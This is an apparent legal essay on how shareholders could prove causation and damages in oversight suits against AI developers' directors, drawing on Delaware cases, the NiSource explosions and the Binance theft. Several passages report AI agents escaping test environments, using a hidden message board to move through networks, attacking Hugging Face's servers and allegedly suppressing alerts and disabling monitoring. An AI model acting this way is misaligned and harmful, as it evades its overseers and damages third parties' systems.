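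The requirement is reasonable for large companies, whose boards regularly hear about violations. Without it, nearly any past fine could make directors answerable for nearly any later accident. But it also protects boards that know about their risks only in outline. NiSource's board would have been at greater legal risk if someone had sent it the 2015 notice. Shareholders can also claim that directors had no reporting system, which is supposed to prevent that kind of ignorance, but NiSource had a safety committee that met five times a year, and that was enough to defeat such a claim.

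### From the boardroom to the loss

A shareholder can start a red-flag claim by showing that the warnings the board received resembled the later accident. To win damages, the shareholder would also have to connect the board's failure to a missing safeguard, the missing safeguard to the accident, and the accident to the company's loss.

If NiSource's directors had read the 2015 notice and consciously ignored it, the shareholder would have to reconstruct what a functioning board would have done. Perhaps it would have asked management for a solution, and management would have made crews find and move the pressure lines before disconnecting a main. The crew in Lawrence would then have had to follow that rule.

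Some of this looks provable. Eleven technicians at the subsidiary looked after the pressure lines and knew a great deal about their locations. Nobody from their department signed either of the Lawrence project's two safety reviews. If a rule had required their department's signature, a technician might well have noticed the problem. The last step is even easier to prove, because the fines and the settlement with Massachusetts followed directly from the explosions.

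Each step can be likely even when the whole sequence is not. Suppose that preventing the explosions required the board to demand action, management to write a good rule, the crew to follow it, and the rule to work. If each step had an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the chance of avoiding the disaster was 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. That is too low in a civil case, where the plaintiff normally has to show that something is more likely than not.

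Shifting the burden would not change that result, because the directors could show a 59 percent chance that the explosions would have happened anyway. Who bears the burden matters when the judge cannot estimate the chances, perhaps because nobody knows how management would have responded. Resolving doubts against the directors could help the shareholder more, because a judge might then assume that management would have obeyed a clear instruction from the board. That assumption would raise the chance of avoiding the disaster to about 51 percent.

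#### The inattentive Mr. Andrews

*Barnes v. Andrews*, a 1924 federal case from New York, shows how a claim can fail on causation. Andrews was a director of a company formed to make engine starters. Production fell behind and the company ran out of money. The board met only twice while he was a director, and he attended one of those meetings. Otherwise he relied on informal conversations with Maynard, who ran the company.

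Judge Learned Hand found that Andrews had neglected his duty by not pressing Maynard for details, which would have shown him how serious the delays were. But Hand refused to make him pay. The plaintiff had to prove that a diligent director would have prevented a loss, and how large that loss was, but had not tried to prove either.

Hand then imagined that Andrews had known everything that came out at trial. The trouble might have come from the engineer, the factory manager or the executives. Andrews could have proposed firing the factory manager, but the other directors might have refused, and a replacement hired mid-crisis might have done no better. He could not have run the factory himself; Hand thought he would only have been "adding another cook to the broth."

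Hand contrasted this with cases about illegal loans. If a director ignores an illegal loan, a judge can fairly infer that a protest would have stopped it, and the loss is the money lent. There is no such figure for general mismanagement. Hand also rejected shifting the burden of proof to directors, because any director shown to be slack would then have to answer for the difference between the company's actual fortunes and some imagined success. He thought "No men of sense would take the office" on those terms.

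Allen relied on *Barnes* when he first ruled for Technicolor's directors, but the Supreme Court said that *Barnes* was a tort case and did not control a claim for breach of a director's duty to the company. *Barnes* also differs from a modern oversight suit in two ways that help shareholders. First, Andrews was honest but careless, while an oversight claim requires bad faith, so a judge has less reason to worry about frightening decent people away from boards. Second, Andrews was one director who would have had to persuade the others. When shareholders sue a whole board, the directors cannot easily argue that nobody would have listened to them, because together they could have given the order.

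One side or the other must still answer Hand's practical question of what the board should have done and whether it would have worked.

### What this would mean for an AI developer

A shareholder suing an AI developer's directors would have the strongest case if the directors had received a specific warning before a similar incident. Suppose a developer's board received reports of agents escaping from their test environments, and another agent then escaped and attacked a stranger's computers. The reports would resemble the attack much more closely than Ohio's abandoned pipe resembled the explosions in Lawrence. The shareholder would still need to show that the directors saw the reports in time, because under *Hamrock* the engineers' knowledge would not be enough.

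Broader warnings would probably not be enough. A board may hear every quarter that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but by McCormick's reasoning that is a general risk. A report that a chatbot had given a user dangerous medical advice would be weak evidence that an agent might break into a bank. Judges have compared warnings with disasters in industries where similar accidents tend to recur. The first disaster of its kind has no close precedent, so strictly requiring the warning to resemble the disaster protects directors most when the technology is newest.

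Shareholders could avoid that requirement by alleging that the board had no system for monitoring safety. They would then have to prove what such a system would have reported. Blue Bell had positive listeria tests on file, so it is easy to say what a proper report to its board would have contained. An AI developer that tests its models but never tells the board the results would leave similar evidence. If the developer hardly tested its models, there would be little evidence, and its shareholders might lose unless the judge resolved the doubt against the directors.

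What the shareholder must prove also depends on which step the board failed to take. Delaying the release of a particular model is rather like refusing an illegal loan, because the board could have ordered it and prevented the loss from that release, at least until the model came out. A complaint that the directors should have built a better safety culture is closer to the one against Andrews, because the shareholder would have to show which safeguard that culture would have produced and why it would have stopped the system that caused the harm.

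## How could causation be shown when AI harm is diffuse or has several causes?

Investigators traced the Massachusetts gas explosions to one crew and one disconnected main. An AI disaster may be harder to trace, because a criminal may have used the model, any of several models may have caused the harm, or the harm may build up so slowly that nobody can tell which injuries the model caused. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) similarly divides AI risks into accidents, misuse and "structural risks", which arise when a technology changes the society around it.

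The causal chain runs from the board's failure to a missing safeguard, then to the harm, and finally to the company's loss. Which link is hardest to prove depends on the kind of harm.

### An agent attacks a known victim

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is an easy case in one respect, because computers recorded it. Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 attack events, according to The Record. Its staff first tried to analyze them with leading AI models, but the models' safety filters interfered, so they used open-source models to reconstruct the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to "an autonomous AI agent system". Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agent was its own. OpenAI's security team had independently noticed the strange activity, and the two companies then investigated together.

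Little doubt remains about who did the damage. OpenAI's technical report, as summarized in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), even distinguishes between the two models involved and identifies an unreleased research model as mainly responsible. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The weakest causal link is between the board of directors and the missing safeguard. About six weeks before the attack, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and using an improvised message board. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

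These warnings closely resemble the attack, but according to published accounts, employees had them, and employees' knowledge was not enough in *Hamrock*. The June alert came about two weeks before the attack, so the directors may not have met in between. A shareholder might do better to argue that the board should have required staff to report every escape immediately.

Board papers would show what the directors knew. Incident reports would show when employees learned of the escapes, and internal evaluations whether the company knew its models tended to attack other systems. A security expert could then testify whether a particular safeguard would have worked. For instance, stopping the June test would have helped only if staff had also fixed the test environment before using it again.

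Some of this evidence may be missing. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted documents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI had found that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If agents can do that, an empty log is poor evidence that nothing happened.

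### A criminal uses the model

If a thief uses an AI model to break into a bank, the developer's directors will say that the thief caused the loss. Under tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, a later crime can relieve an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility, but usually not if the earlier wrongdoer should have taken precautions against that kind of crime. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken front-door lock can be liable when an intruder attacks a tenant.

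Kierans and colleagues find the same principle in nuclear power, where an operator with inadequate security remains liable for harm that other people cause. They think AI companies should be liable for misuse of their systems on similar terms. Blycha and colleagues add that a defendant needs to have foreseen only the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. In their view, published reports of agents exceeding their instructions have made such harm foreseeable.

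These rules decide whether the company owes the victims anything. Directors have more protection, because judges look for a warning that closely matched the disaster. A developer could have to compensate the victims of a crime it should have expected, while its directors owe the developer nothing because nobody had warned them about anything similar.

In the SolarWinds decision that the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed, Vice Chancellor Glasscock doubted that a board's failure is connected closely enough to a crime by outsiders to make the directors liable. He relied on a 2021 ruling about a data breach at the hotel company Marriott that called Marriott "the victim of an illegal act rather than the perpetrator." That reasoning fits an AI developer less well if someone uses its model to rob a bank, because the developer is not the victim. But the developer did not commit the robbery, and no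 Delaware court has said how to treat a company that supplied the tool.

*Caremark Liability for Misleading Cybersecurity Disclosure* (Arlen, 2025) explains what a shareholder would have to prove about causation in a suit over a company's false statements about its security, rather than over the hack itself. The shareholder would have to show that the company would not have made the statements if the directors had done their job, and that the statements were a substantial factor in the company's losses. Fines and lawsuits over the statements would easily qualify as such losses. The cost of the hack would qualify only in rare cases, where the security flaws were so serious that directors acting in good faith would have had to fix them, not just disclose them.

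Arlen points out that SolarWinds's license revenue fell by more than 25 percent after its hack, while the stock of Marriott, which had not misled business customers in this way, recovered quickly after its data breach. The comparison is suggestive, but a hotel guest has less reason to leave after a breach than a government agency does after spies get in through its network software.

#### Would the attack have succeeded anyway?

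In a misuse case, the hardest thing to prove is usually that the model made a difference. If attackers have a 30 percent chance of success with ordinary tools and a 50 percent chance with the model, then out of every 50 successes with the model, 30 would have happened without it. So if they use the model and succeed, the chance that it made the difference is only 40 percent. For that chance to exceed 50 percent, the model would have to more than double the attackers' chance of success.

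A developer's own tests could supply the missing figure. Some developers run "uplift" studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model. In 2025 Anthropic reported a trial in which participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. A study like that would be much stronger evidence than an expert's guess, although a better score on a written plan is not the same as a better chance of carrying it out.

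Usage logs could show what the model told the attackers, and an expert could check whether the attackers could have found that information elsewhere. But when people download a model and run it on their own computers, its developer usually has no logs.

#### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, an accusation North Korea denies. The next day, before Binance had explained what happened, Sinkewicz (2026), in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, reported a prediction that AI would bring many more such attacks. Landymore (2026), in *Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blamed employees who let AI write their code.

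Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarizes the company's own account:

- In June an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance replaced his computer, but by then they had learned whom he worked with.
- In September someone posing as a project director at a company that did not exist contacted another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, he downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
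- On October 20 the attackers used his computer, together with one of Binance's internal AI tools, to take over the systems of two more developers.
- Nine days later they used stolen credentials to attack the service that authorizes transfers, and emptied the exchange's wallets.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element of the hack was the use of Binance's AI tool. Segal said of the other steps, "None of it required a model."

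Segal is probably right about how ordinary the attack was, but that does not settle whether AI caused the loss, because but-for causation does not depend on how many steps involved AI. The AI tool was a cause of the entire theft if the attackers could not have reached the last two developers without it, but not if they would have got there some other way. They had already broken into two engineers' computers without its help, so they might well have managed it again, perhaps a few weeks later. The tool's logs would show what it did for them, and an expert could test whether the access they already had would have been enough to reach the last two developers.

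How much this matters depends on which company's directors the shareholder sues. If a Delaware company suffered the same theft, a shareholder suing its directors could point to weak security at any step, whether or not that step involved AI. A shareholder of an outside developer that had supplied the AI tool would have to show that the theft would not have happened without the tool.

### A slow harm to millions of people

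Some harms have no single incident to investigate. If chatbots made millions of users slightly more anxious or isolated, most of those harmed would never know the cause. It might be easier to prove that the board was warned than in the Hugging Face case, since complaints and research would have years to reach it. The hardest thing to prove would be that the product caused each person's injury.

Social media illustrates the problem. The California Attorney General's Office reports that adolescents who spend more than three hours a day on it face double the risk of poor mental health. If 10 out of 100 light users become depressed and 20 out of 100 heavy users do, about 10 of those 20 would have become depressed anyway. For any one depressed heavy user, the chance that social media was the cause is then 50 percent, and a civil court requires more than 50 percent. This assumes that heavy use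 caused the extra cases, but teenagers who are already unhappy may spend more time online.

A developer may have better evidence than any outside researcher. Software companies often test a new feature by giving it to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. If the users with the feature became more distressed than the others, the company could not explain the result by saying they were different to begin with. Usage logs could also show how much each person had used the product. A shareholder would still need to show that the board saw such results or avoided asking for them.

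A state can sometimes collect penalties without proving each injury. Florida's suit against OpenAI seeks up to $10,000 for each violation of its deceptive-practices law, according to PPC Land (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) quotes the state's attorney general as saying the product reached "millions of Floridians". To collect a penalty for deception, the state would have to prove the deception but not that it made a particular user ill. At the highest rate, 100,000 violations would cost OpenAI $1 billion. The suit also includes claims for negligence and defective products, where the usual proof of injury would still matter.

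### When the cause is only probable

Under the ordinary more-likely-than-not rule, victims recover either all of their losses or nothing. If a disaster costs outsiders $40 billion, and there is a 40 percent chance that one developer's model was the source and a 60 percent chance that it was one of several others, the victims recover nothing from that developer. If the chance were 51 percent instead of 40, the developer could owe all $40 billion.

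The rule can be defended as producing the fewest mistakes, since a judge who clears this developer will be right six times in ten. But across ten such disasters, the developer would probably have caused about four, with $160 billion in losses, and would pay for none of them. Courts and scholars have developed several ways around the rule.

#### Market-share liability

Between the 1940s and 1971, American doctors prescribed a drug called DES to prevent miscarriages. Some of the daughters born from those pregnancies developed cancer many years later. Around 200 companies had made the drug to the same formula, and few of the daughters could find out which company had made the pills their mothers took. In 1980 the California Supreme Court let them sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES sold. Each company would pay damages in proportion to its share of the market unless it could prove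 it had not made the pills that the plaintiff's mother took.

New York and a few other states adopted versions of this rule, while others, including Illinois and Iowa, refused. Wisconsin later allowed a similar approach for lead pigment in paint. Courts have mostly rejected the rule for asbestos, because some asbestos products are much more dangerous than others.

Like asbestos products, AI models vary in how dangerous they are, which is a problem for market-share liability. Two models with equal sales may differ greatly in how readily they help an attacker, so market share is a poor guide to which one caused the harm. The rule is also meant for victims who cannot identify the product, and a chatbot user generally can. It would fit best if an agent of unknown origin caused the harm and all the suspected models were about equally dangerous. Blycha and colleagues propose registering every agent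 to a legally responsible person so that its origin is known.

#### Loss of a chance

About half the American states allow some compensation for the lost chance of survival when a doctor's mistake reduces it. In a 2008 Massachusetts case, a man died of stomach cancer after his doctor failed to diagnose it. With proper care, he would have had a 37.5 percent chance of surviving. Under the ordinary rule, his family would have lost because he would probably have died anyway. The jury valued the death at $875,000, and the court upheld an award of 37.5 percent of that, about $328,000.

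American courts rarely apply the loss-of-chance doctrine outside medicine, and in 1994 the Delaware Supreme Court rejected it under the state's wrongful death statute. It would suit oversight cases rather well. If a functioning board would have had a 41 percent chance of preventing an explosion, as in the NiSource calculation, the directors would owe 41 percent of the company's loss instead of nothing. Court of Chancery judges have considerable freedom to choose a remedy for disloyalty, but no Delaware court has applied the doctrine to an oversight claim.

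#### Proportional liability

A general rule of proportional liability would make each defendant pay in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. In the example, the developer would pay 40 percent of $40 billion, or $16 billion. Its rivals would pay the other $24 billion if they had also been at fault and the victims could identify them.

American courts have not accepted this as a general rule. They do routinely divide damages among people who have all been proved to have caused an injury, for instance by assigning 70 percent of the fault to a careless driver and 30 percent to a careless cyclist. Those percentages measure each person's share of the fault, not the probability that the person caused the injury.

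Settlements can compensate people who cannot prove what caused their harm. Veterans of the Vietnam War sued the makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide that they blamed for cancers and other illnesses. Jack Weinstein, the judge in the case, favored compensation in proportion to the probability that a defendant had caused the harm. In 1984 the companies agreed to pay $180 million, and disabled veterans could then collect from the fund without proving what had made them ill. Weinstein dismissed the claims of veterans who had stayed out of the settlement because they could not prove causation.

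| Rule | What the developer pays in the example | Use in American courts |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Nothing | Nearly all civil claims |
| Market share | $16 billion, if it has 40 percent of the market | Mainly DES, in a minority of states |
| Loss of a chance | $16 billion, if its carelessness removed a 40 percent chance of avoiding the disaster | Mainly medical malpractice, in about half the states |
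| Proportional liability | $16 billion | Not accepted as a general rule |

The choice of rule would also change what shareholders could claim. Under the ordinary rule, the developer might lose only its legal fees and some customers. Under a proportional rule, it would lose another $16 billion, and a shareholder could sue the directors for that amount. The shareholder would not have to prove that the developer's model caused the disaster. If the board should have kept the model off the market, that decision would have saved the developer the $16 billion even if another company's model was the cause.

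### When the company has already paid

Unlike victims suing for themselves, shareholders in a derivative suit do not need to prove each victim's case once the company has paid a fine or settlement, because the payment is the company's loss. The opioid wholesalers agreed to pay up to $21 billion without anyone establishing whose pills had caused each death. Their shareholders could cite the settlement as the company's loss and concentrate on what the directors had done.

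A shareholder's suit depends on someone else having made the company pay. If a chatbot cost each of 20 million users $200, the total harm would be $4 billion. But few people would sue over $200, and a class action might fail because each user would have to prove causation separately. If no regulator acted either, the company would have no payment to recover, and its directors might owe it nothing even if they had ignored the harm in bad faith.

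#### Did the board's failure cause the settlement?

Directors can object that a settlement is voluntary. Companies settle doubtful claims to save legal fees, to end bad publicity or to avoid a small risk of ruin. A company with a 10 percent chance of losing a $40 billion case might sensibly pay $3 billion to settle, even though it would probably win. The wholesalers won a trial in West Virginia in 2022, a year after agreeing to the $21 billion deal, although an appeals court revived that case in 2025.

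Binance's promise to cover its customers' losses raises the same issue. By early November about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted. Even if Binance gets all of that back, the promise will cost it around $3.45 billion. Directors in that position could say the company had chosen to be generous. A shareholder would answer that the company had little choice, because customers would abandon an exchange that let them lose their money.

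The objection defeats claims where the company would have faced the same lawsuit and settled for the same amount under a diligent board, because the board's failure then cost the company nothing. If a diligent board would have kept the company out of the lawsuit, the directors caused the loss of the whole settlement. Where diligence would have reduced the settlement but not prevented the lawsuit, a rival's settlement may be a useful benchmark. If a careful developer of similar size settled similar claims for $2 billion and the neglectful one paid $6 billion, the neglect may have cost about $4 billion.

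Contract law addresses a similar problem. When a company settles a claim and then seeks reimbursement from someone who promised to cover its losses, American courts often require only that the company faced a real risk of liability and settled for a reasonable sum, provided the other party had a chance to take over the defense. A Delaware judge could apply the same test to directors, who usually have far more control over a settlement than an outsider would. Directors who approved a settlement as good for the company would also struggle to argue later that it was unnecessary. If they overpaid to protect themselves, as Meta's shareholders alleged, the excess would result from a different breach of duty.

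The shareholder would still need other evidence that the company broke the law, such as incident reports or employees' testimony, because American rules of evidence generally prevent a party from using a settlement to show that the settled claim was valid.

The most useful document might be the legal advice the board received before it settled. If the company's lawyers had warned that the ignored safety reports would add $2 billion to the settlement, the shareholder would have the causal link and a figure. Such advice is normally confidential, but Delaware judges sometimes release it to shareholders who have good cause and cannot get the information elsewhere.

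## How is the company's loss measured, and are its gains deducted?

A settlement is a definite amount, but a disaster usually costs a company more than it pays in settlements, and the conduct that caused the disaster may also have made the company money. In the earlier example, a developer worth $100 billion loses $10 billion when its AI system causes $40 billion of harm to outsiders. It pays out $6 billion and loses $4 billion of business value. Its shareholders could prove the $6 billion from bank records, but proving the $4 billion would depend on forecasts. If the developer had earned $7 billion by releasing the system early, the directors would ask the judge to subtract that gain from the loss.

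### From bills to forecasts

A company's out-of-pocket expenses are its easiest losses to prove. Laster (2010), in *Pfeiffer v. Toll, et al*, listed the obvious ones, including the cost of regulatory proceedings and internal investigations, professional fees, fines, and court judgments against the company. The directors in that case had allegedly sold stock on inside information, but most corporate disasters lead to the same kinds of expenses. Laster's example was the insurer AIG, which had spent more than $1.6 billion resolving lawsuits and government actions. Shareholders can add up such payments, as Meta's shareholders did with the regulator's penalty and other legal costs.

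Repair costs need more careful measurement, because a careful board would have spent some of the money anyway. Suppose a developer spends $300 million on secure test facilities after an accident, and could have built them two years earlier for $200 million. The neglect cost it $100 million. That figure is slightly too high, because the developer had the use of the $200 million for two years, which was worth about $20 million at 5 percent a year. If the new facilities are also better than the ones a careful board would have built, part of the $300 million paid for an upgrade and isn't a loss.

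To prove lost profits, shareholders have to compare what the company earned with what it would have earned without the accident. If customers cancel $1 billion of contracts, and serving them would have cost the company $600 million in computing and staff, it has lost $400 million. An expert can estimate the missing sales from the company's past growth or from the sales of rivals that had no accident. Both are poor guides in an industry that changes as fast as AI, where a rival may have released a better model in the same month as the accident.

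Lost business value is the hardest loss to prove because it consists of future profits. An expert forecasts those profits year by year and discounts them because a dollar in ten years is worth less than a dollar today. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a loss of $400 million a year for ten years has a present value of about $2.5 billion. If customers come back after five years, the figure is about $1.5 billion, so the assumption about when they return changes the claim by almost $1 billion. Shareholders also cannot claim the same year's profits twice, once as lost profits and again as part of the lost business value.

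### Is a fall in the share price a loss?

The fall in a listed company's share price seems to be an easy measure of its loss. If the developer's stock falls 10 percent after the accident, its market value drops by $10 billion, and shareholders may be tempted to claim that amount.

A lower share price takes no money out of the company, which does not own the shares that investors trade. The price is the market's estimate of what the company will earn and have to pay, so a fall is evidence of the company's loss rather than a further loss to add to the fines and lost sales. That evidence can be misleading. If the developer had hidden bad safety results, part of the fall only corrects investors' earlier overvaluation, and the company never had that value to lose. Investors may also be reacting to fears of a disaster that has not happened.

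#### Event studies

Economists use an event study to separate the effect of the news from the market's ordinary movements. They use perhaps a year of trading before the event to estimate how the stock usually moves with the market. Suppose the developer's stock tends to move 1.5 percent for every 1 percent move in an index of technology companies. On the day the accident becomes public, the index falls 2 percent, so the stock should fall about 3 percent. If it falls 11 percent, the unexplained part is 8 percentage points, or $8 billion for a company worth $100 billion.

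The economists then check whether chance could explain the difference, since every stock has unexplained moves on ordinary days. If the standard deviation of those moves, roughly their typical size, is 2.5 percent for this stock, an 8 percent move is very unlikely to be chance. Economists usually want a move of about two standard deviations, here 5 percent, before they attribute it to the news. An unexplained fall of 4 percent would fall short, so a volatile company could lose $4 billion of value in a day without an event study confirming that the news caused the loss.

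The method works best when one clear piece of news arrives on one day. AI accidents may not become public that way. Hugging Face, for instance, disclosed the July 2026 attack five days before OpenAI said the agents were its own. Other news can break on the same day, and investors can overreact and change their minds within a week. If an accident makes investors expect stricter rules for every AI company, the index will fall too, and the study will attribute part of the developer's loss to the market. A company whose stock isn't publicly traded has no daily price to study.

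#### Booth's collateral damage

Shareholders may also disagree about which kind of lawsuit should recover a fall in the share price. Booth (2020), in *OOPs!*, discusses suits by investors who bought stock while a company was hiding bad news. He imagines a company with one million shares trading at $12. It loses a big customer and has an even chance of finding another. If it told investors, the price would fall to $11. Instead, the chief executive assures them that earnings are on track. No new customer appears, and when the truth comes out six months later, the price falls to $8.

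An investor who bought at $12 has lost $4 a share, but Booth thinks the deception took only $1 of that from the investor, because the stock was overpriced by $1. Another $1 is bad luck, because the company failed to replace the customer. The last $2 reflects the fines, lawsuits and legal fees that investors now expect, and perhaps their loss of trust in the managers. Booth calls this $2 a share, or $2 million in total, "collateral damage" and argues that the company has suffered it, so a derivative suit should recover it for all the shareholders.

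Booth's reason is partly practical. If investors claim the $2 from the company in a class action, the company pays them with money that belongs to its shareholders, many of whom are the same investors. In a derivative suit, the people who lied pay instead.

His argument would help the shareholders of an AI developer that had concealed its agents' escapes, because it treats damage to the company's reputation as the company's own loss. Measuring that loss is harder. By the time of a trial, the company will have paid most of the fines and legal fees, and its accounts will be better evidence of those than its share price. That leaves the loss of trust, which can raise the return investors want. If they want 10 percent, a company that earns $1 million a year is worth $10 million. If they trust it less and want 12 percent, it is worth about $8.3 million. The higher return is a real cost to a company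 that has to keep raising money, as many AI developers do. A company that never needs new money pays nothing extra, even though its shares are worth less.

### How certain must the figure be?

Delaware judges accept estimates of the loss but not guesses. In *OptimisCorp v. Atkins*, Zurn (2026) repeated the usual test of whether the evidence gives the judge a basis for a "responsible" estimate. The plaintiff proved a breach of duty and asked for more than $12 million but received $1.

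The case was not about oversight. OptimisCorp ran physical therapy clinics. Three of its shareholders had brought a claim on its behalf against its former lawyer and had won about $5.3 million in damages, plus legal fees, costs and interest. They distrusted the chief executive, so they had their own lawyers hold the money while they tried to distribute it to shareholders they considered innocent. The money belonged to the company, and they breached their duties by withholding it for months.

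OptimisCorp argued that the missing cash had made it lose staff, close seven clinics and borrow at extreme rates. One loan worked out at 730 percent a year. Zurn had already found that the delay caused some harm, so the trial was about how much. But payroll records showed that six of the seven clinics were overstaffed while the money was missing. The clinics closed for good in 2020, some of them near one of America's first COVID-19 outbreaks, yet the company's expert never mentioned the pandemic. The company had also been borrowing to repay older loans since before it won the award.

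The defendants' expert noticed that the two claims contradicted each other, because a company that had borrowed the cash it needed could not also have lost its clinics for lack of cash. Shareholders suing over an AI disaster could make the same mistake by claiming both the cost of emergency borrowing and the value of a business that the borrowing had saved.

Zurn accepted that the missing money might have made the company's debts slightly worse, but nobody had given her a reliable way to calculate how much. "Equity is not a license to make stuff up," she wrote, quoting an earlier decision, and she awarded $1 in nominal damages.

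Zurn cited decisions that resolve doubts about damages against disloyal defendants, as Shapira expects judges to do. But this did not help OptimisCorp, which blamed the defendants for everything that had gone wrong since 2013 and so could not isolate the effect of the withheld money. Similarly, if a developer lost customers after an accident in a year when its rivals cut their prices and the market fell, it would have to separate the effects of these causes before a judge could resolve any remaining doubt in its favor.

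A plaintiff who wins only nominal damages does not always have to pay the full legal bill. Zurn noted that a judge may order the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees after an "egregious" act of disloyalty that caused harm that is hard to quantify. She refused to do so here because she believed the defendants had not meant to hurt the company. A court might be less lenient with a board that had consciously ignored a deadly risk.

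### Where the net-loss rule comes from

After measuring the company's loss, a judge may deduct what the company gained. Under the net-loss rule, directors owe only the amount by which the company's losses from the wrongful conduct exceed its profits from it.

*Strange Bedfellows* (Ryan 1991) traces the rule that gains are deducted to New York, where early cases did not deduct them. In 1909 a judge ordered the managing director of an amusement park to repay $800 of the company's money, which he had given to people who threatened to report the park for opening illegally on Sundays. The judge did not ask how much the park had earned on those Sundays. Later judges worried about giving companies money they had not lost. In 1962 one of them dismissed a shareholder's complaint about antitrust violations, even though the company had paid a $50,000 fine, because the shareholder had not alleged that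 the violations harmed the company overall.

Ryan warned that a crude version of the rule would make these suits almost impossible. If a judge compared a fine with the company's entire income, only a company near bankruptcy could show a net loss.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, softened the rule in its *Principles of Corporate Governance*, which courts may choose to follow. In the draft that Ryan describes, the shareholder must prove only the company's losses, and the directors must prove any gains. Those gains must come from the same transaction, and the judge may still refuse to deduct them if doing so would undermine the law that the company broke. *Shareholder Police Power* (Uebler, 2008) describes the same features in the final version.

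Ryan points out that directors who had to prove the gains would be arguing in public that their company had profited from its crime. For an AI developer, that could be expensive as well as embarrassing. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack seeks any profits from the alleged violations, and a state making such a claim could use directors' sworn evidence that breaking the law had earned the company $7 billion.

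It is unclear whether Delaware follows the net-loss rule. One scholar read a 1979 Delaware Supreme Court decision as adopting it, but Uebler doubts that reading because the court left open whether directors could be liable without actual harm to the company.

### Massey Energy

Delaware's best-known statement about profitable lawbreaking came after an explosion killed 29 miners at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia on April 5, 2010. Shareholders accused Massey's leaders of treating safety law as an obstacle to producing coal. In January 2011 a competitor, Alpha Natural Resources, agreed to buy Massey for about $7.1 billion.

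The sale threatened the lawsuit because Massey's shareholders could not sue on its behalf once they no longer owned its stock. They asked the Court of Chancery to halt the sale, arguing that the price included nothing for the company's claims against its directors.

Strine, then a trial judge, thought the accusations were probably strong enough to survive a motion to dismiss. "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," he wrote in *In re Massey Energy* (2011). In his view, directors who knowingly seek profit by breaking the law are disloyal, even if they believe shareholders will benefit.

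He nevertheless let the sale go ahead. Shapira observes that the timing made Strine consider what the claims were worth as well as what the directors had done. The claims could be worth far less than the loss behind them, because Massey's shareholders would have had to prove that directors knowingly broke the law and then collect the money from individuals and their insurers. Alpha acquired the claims along with the mines. That December, Alpha agreed to pay $209 million to resolve the federal criminal investigation of the disaster. In 2017 the Court of Chancery dismissed what remained of the former shareholders' suit because the claims no longer belonged to them.

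Strine did not have to decide whether Massey's profits from cutting corners would reduce the damages. His opinion settles that such conduct breaches directors' duties, but a judge could accept the whole opinion and still award no damages if the company gained more than it lost.

### What the deduction does to the example

The table applies the rule to the developer that earned $7 billion from releasing its system early.

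| What shareholders prove | Loss | Damages without the rule | Damages after deducting $7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money paid out and lost business value | $10 billion | $10 billion | $3 billion |
| Money paid out only | $6 billion | $6 billion | Nothing |

Anyone can check the $6 billion of bills, but those bills alone are not enough to produce any damages. Shareholders recover something only if they also prove more than $1 billion of lost business value, so the case now depends on forecasts and event studies, the evidence judges trust least.

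#### Would full damages be a windfall?

Uebler, a Delaware lawyer, defends the rule as fair. If the directors had to pay the full $10 billion, the company would recover its losses and keep the $7 billion its misconduct earned. Its shareholders would gain $7 billion from conduct that did $40 billion of harm to other people. With the deduction, the directors pay $3 billion and the company has no net gain or loss. Uebler adds that directors who escape damages can still face criminal penalties, and he thinks prosecutors are the right people to punish them when the company has no net loss.

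Criminal law protects less against neglect than against the deliberate lawbreaking Uebler had in mind. Ryan notes that directors who fail to supervise are less likely to face prosecution than those who take part in a crime.

Shapira calls the net-loss rule outdated and bad policy. Under *Massey*, a profit does not excuse an illegal plan, but the rule makes the directors' liability depend on the outcome. If two boards adopt the same illegal plan and only one company ends up with a net loss, only that company's shareholders have any reason to sue. Uebler would answer that directors who acted in bad faith did so even if the company profited, but that the profit affects how much compensation the company needs.

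Uebler's arithmetic is right, but the windfall he fears is unlikely when the company has lost money overall. For the developer in the example to end up better off than if it had obeyed the law, its directors would have to pay more than $3 billion. The largest American settlement among the cases compared earlier, Boeing's $237.5 million, would still leave the developer almost $2.8 billion worse off. At realistic sums, the rule rarely stops a company from profiting twice. It matters mainly when the gains exceed the losses that shareholders can prove, because it then ends a suit that might have recovered a few hundred million dollars and revealed what the directors knew.

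#### Paying the injured instead

The windfall objection applies only if the money must go to the company. Shapira mentions a proposal by another law professor, Cynthia Williams, to put the proceeds of derivative suits into funds for the people who were hurt. Directors would then pay for the whole loss without enriching shareholders. In the example, a judge might give the company $3 billion for its net loss and the victims the other $7 billion.

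This is the most attractive answer to the windfall problem, and it would give outsiders something from a suit that otherwise provides them nothing. But they would get little at the amounts directors actually pay. The developer's victims have at least $34 billion in uncompensated harm, and a $200 million fund would cover about 0.6 percent of it.

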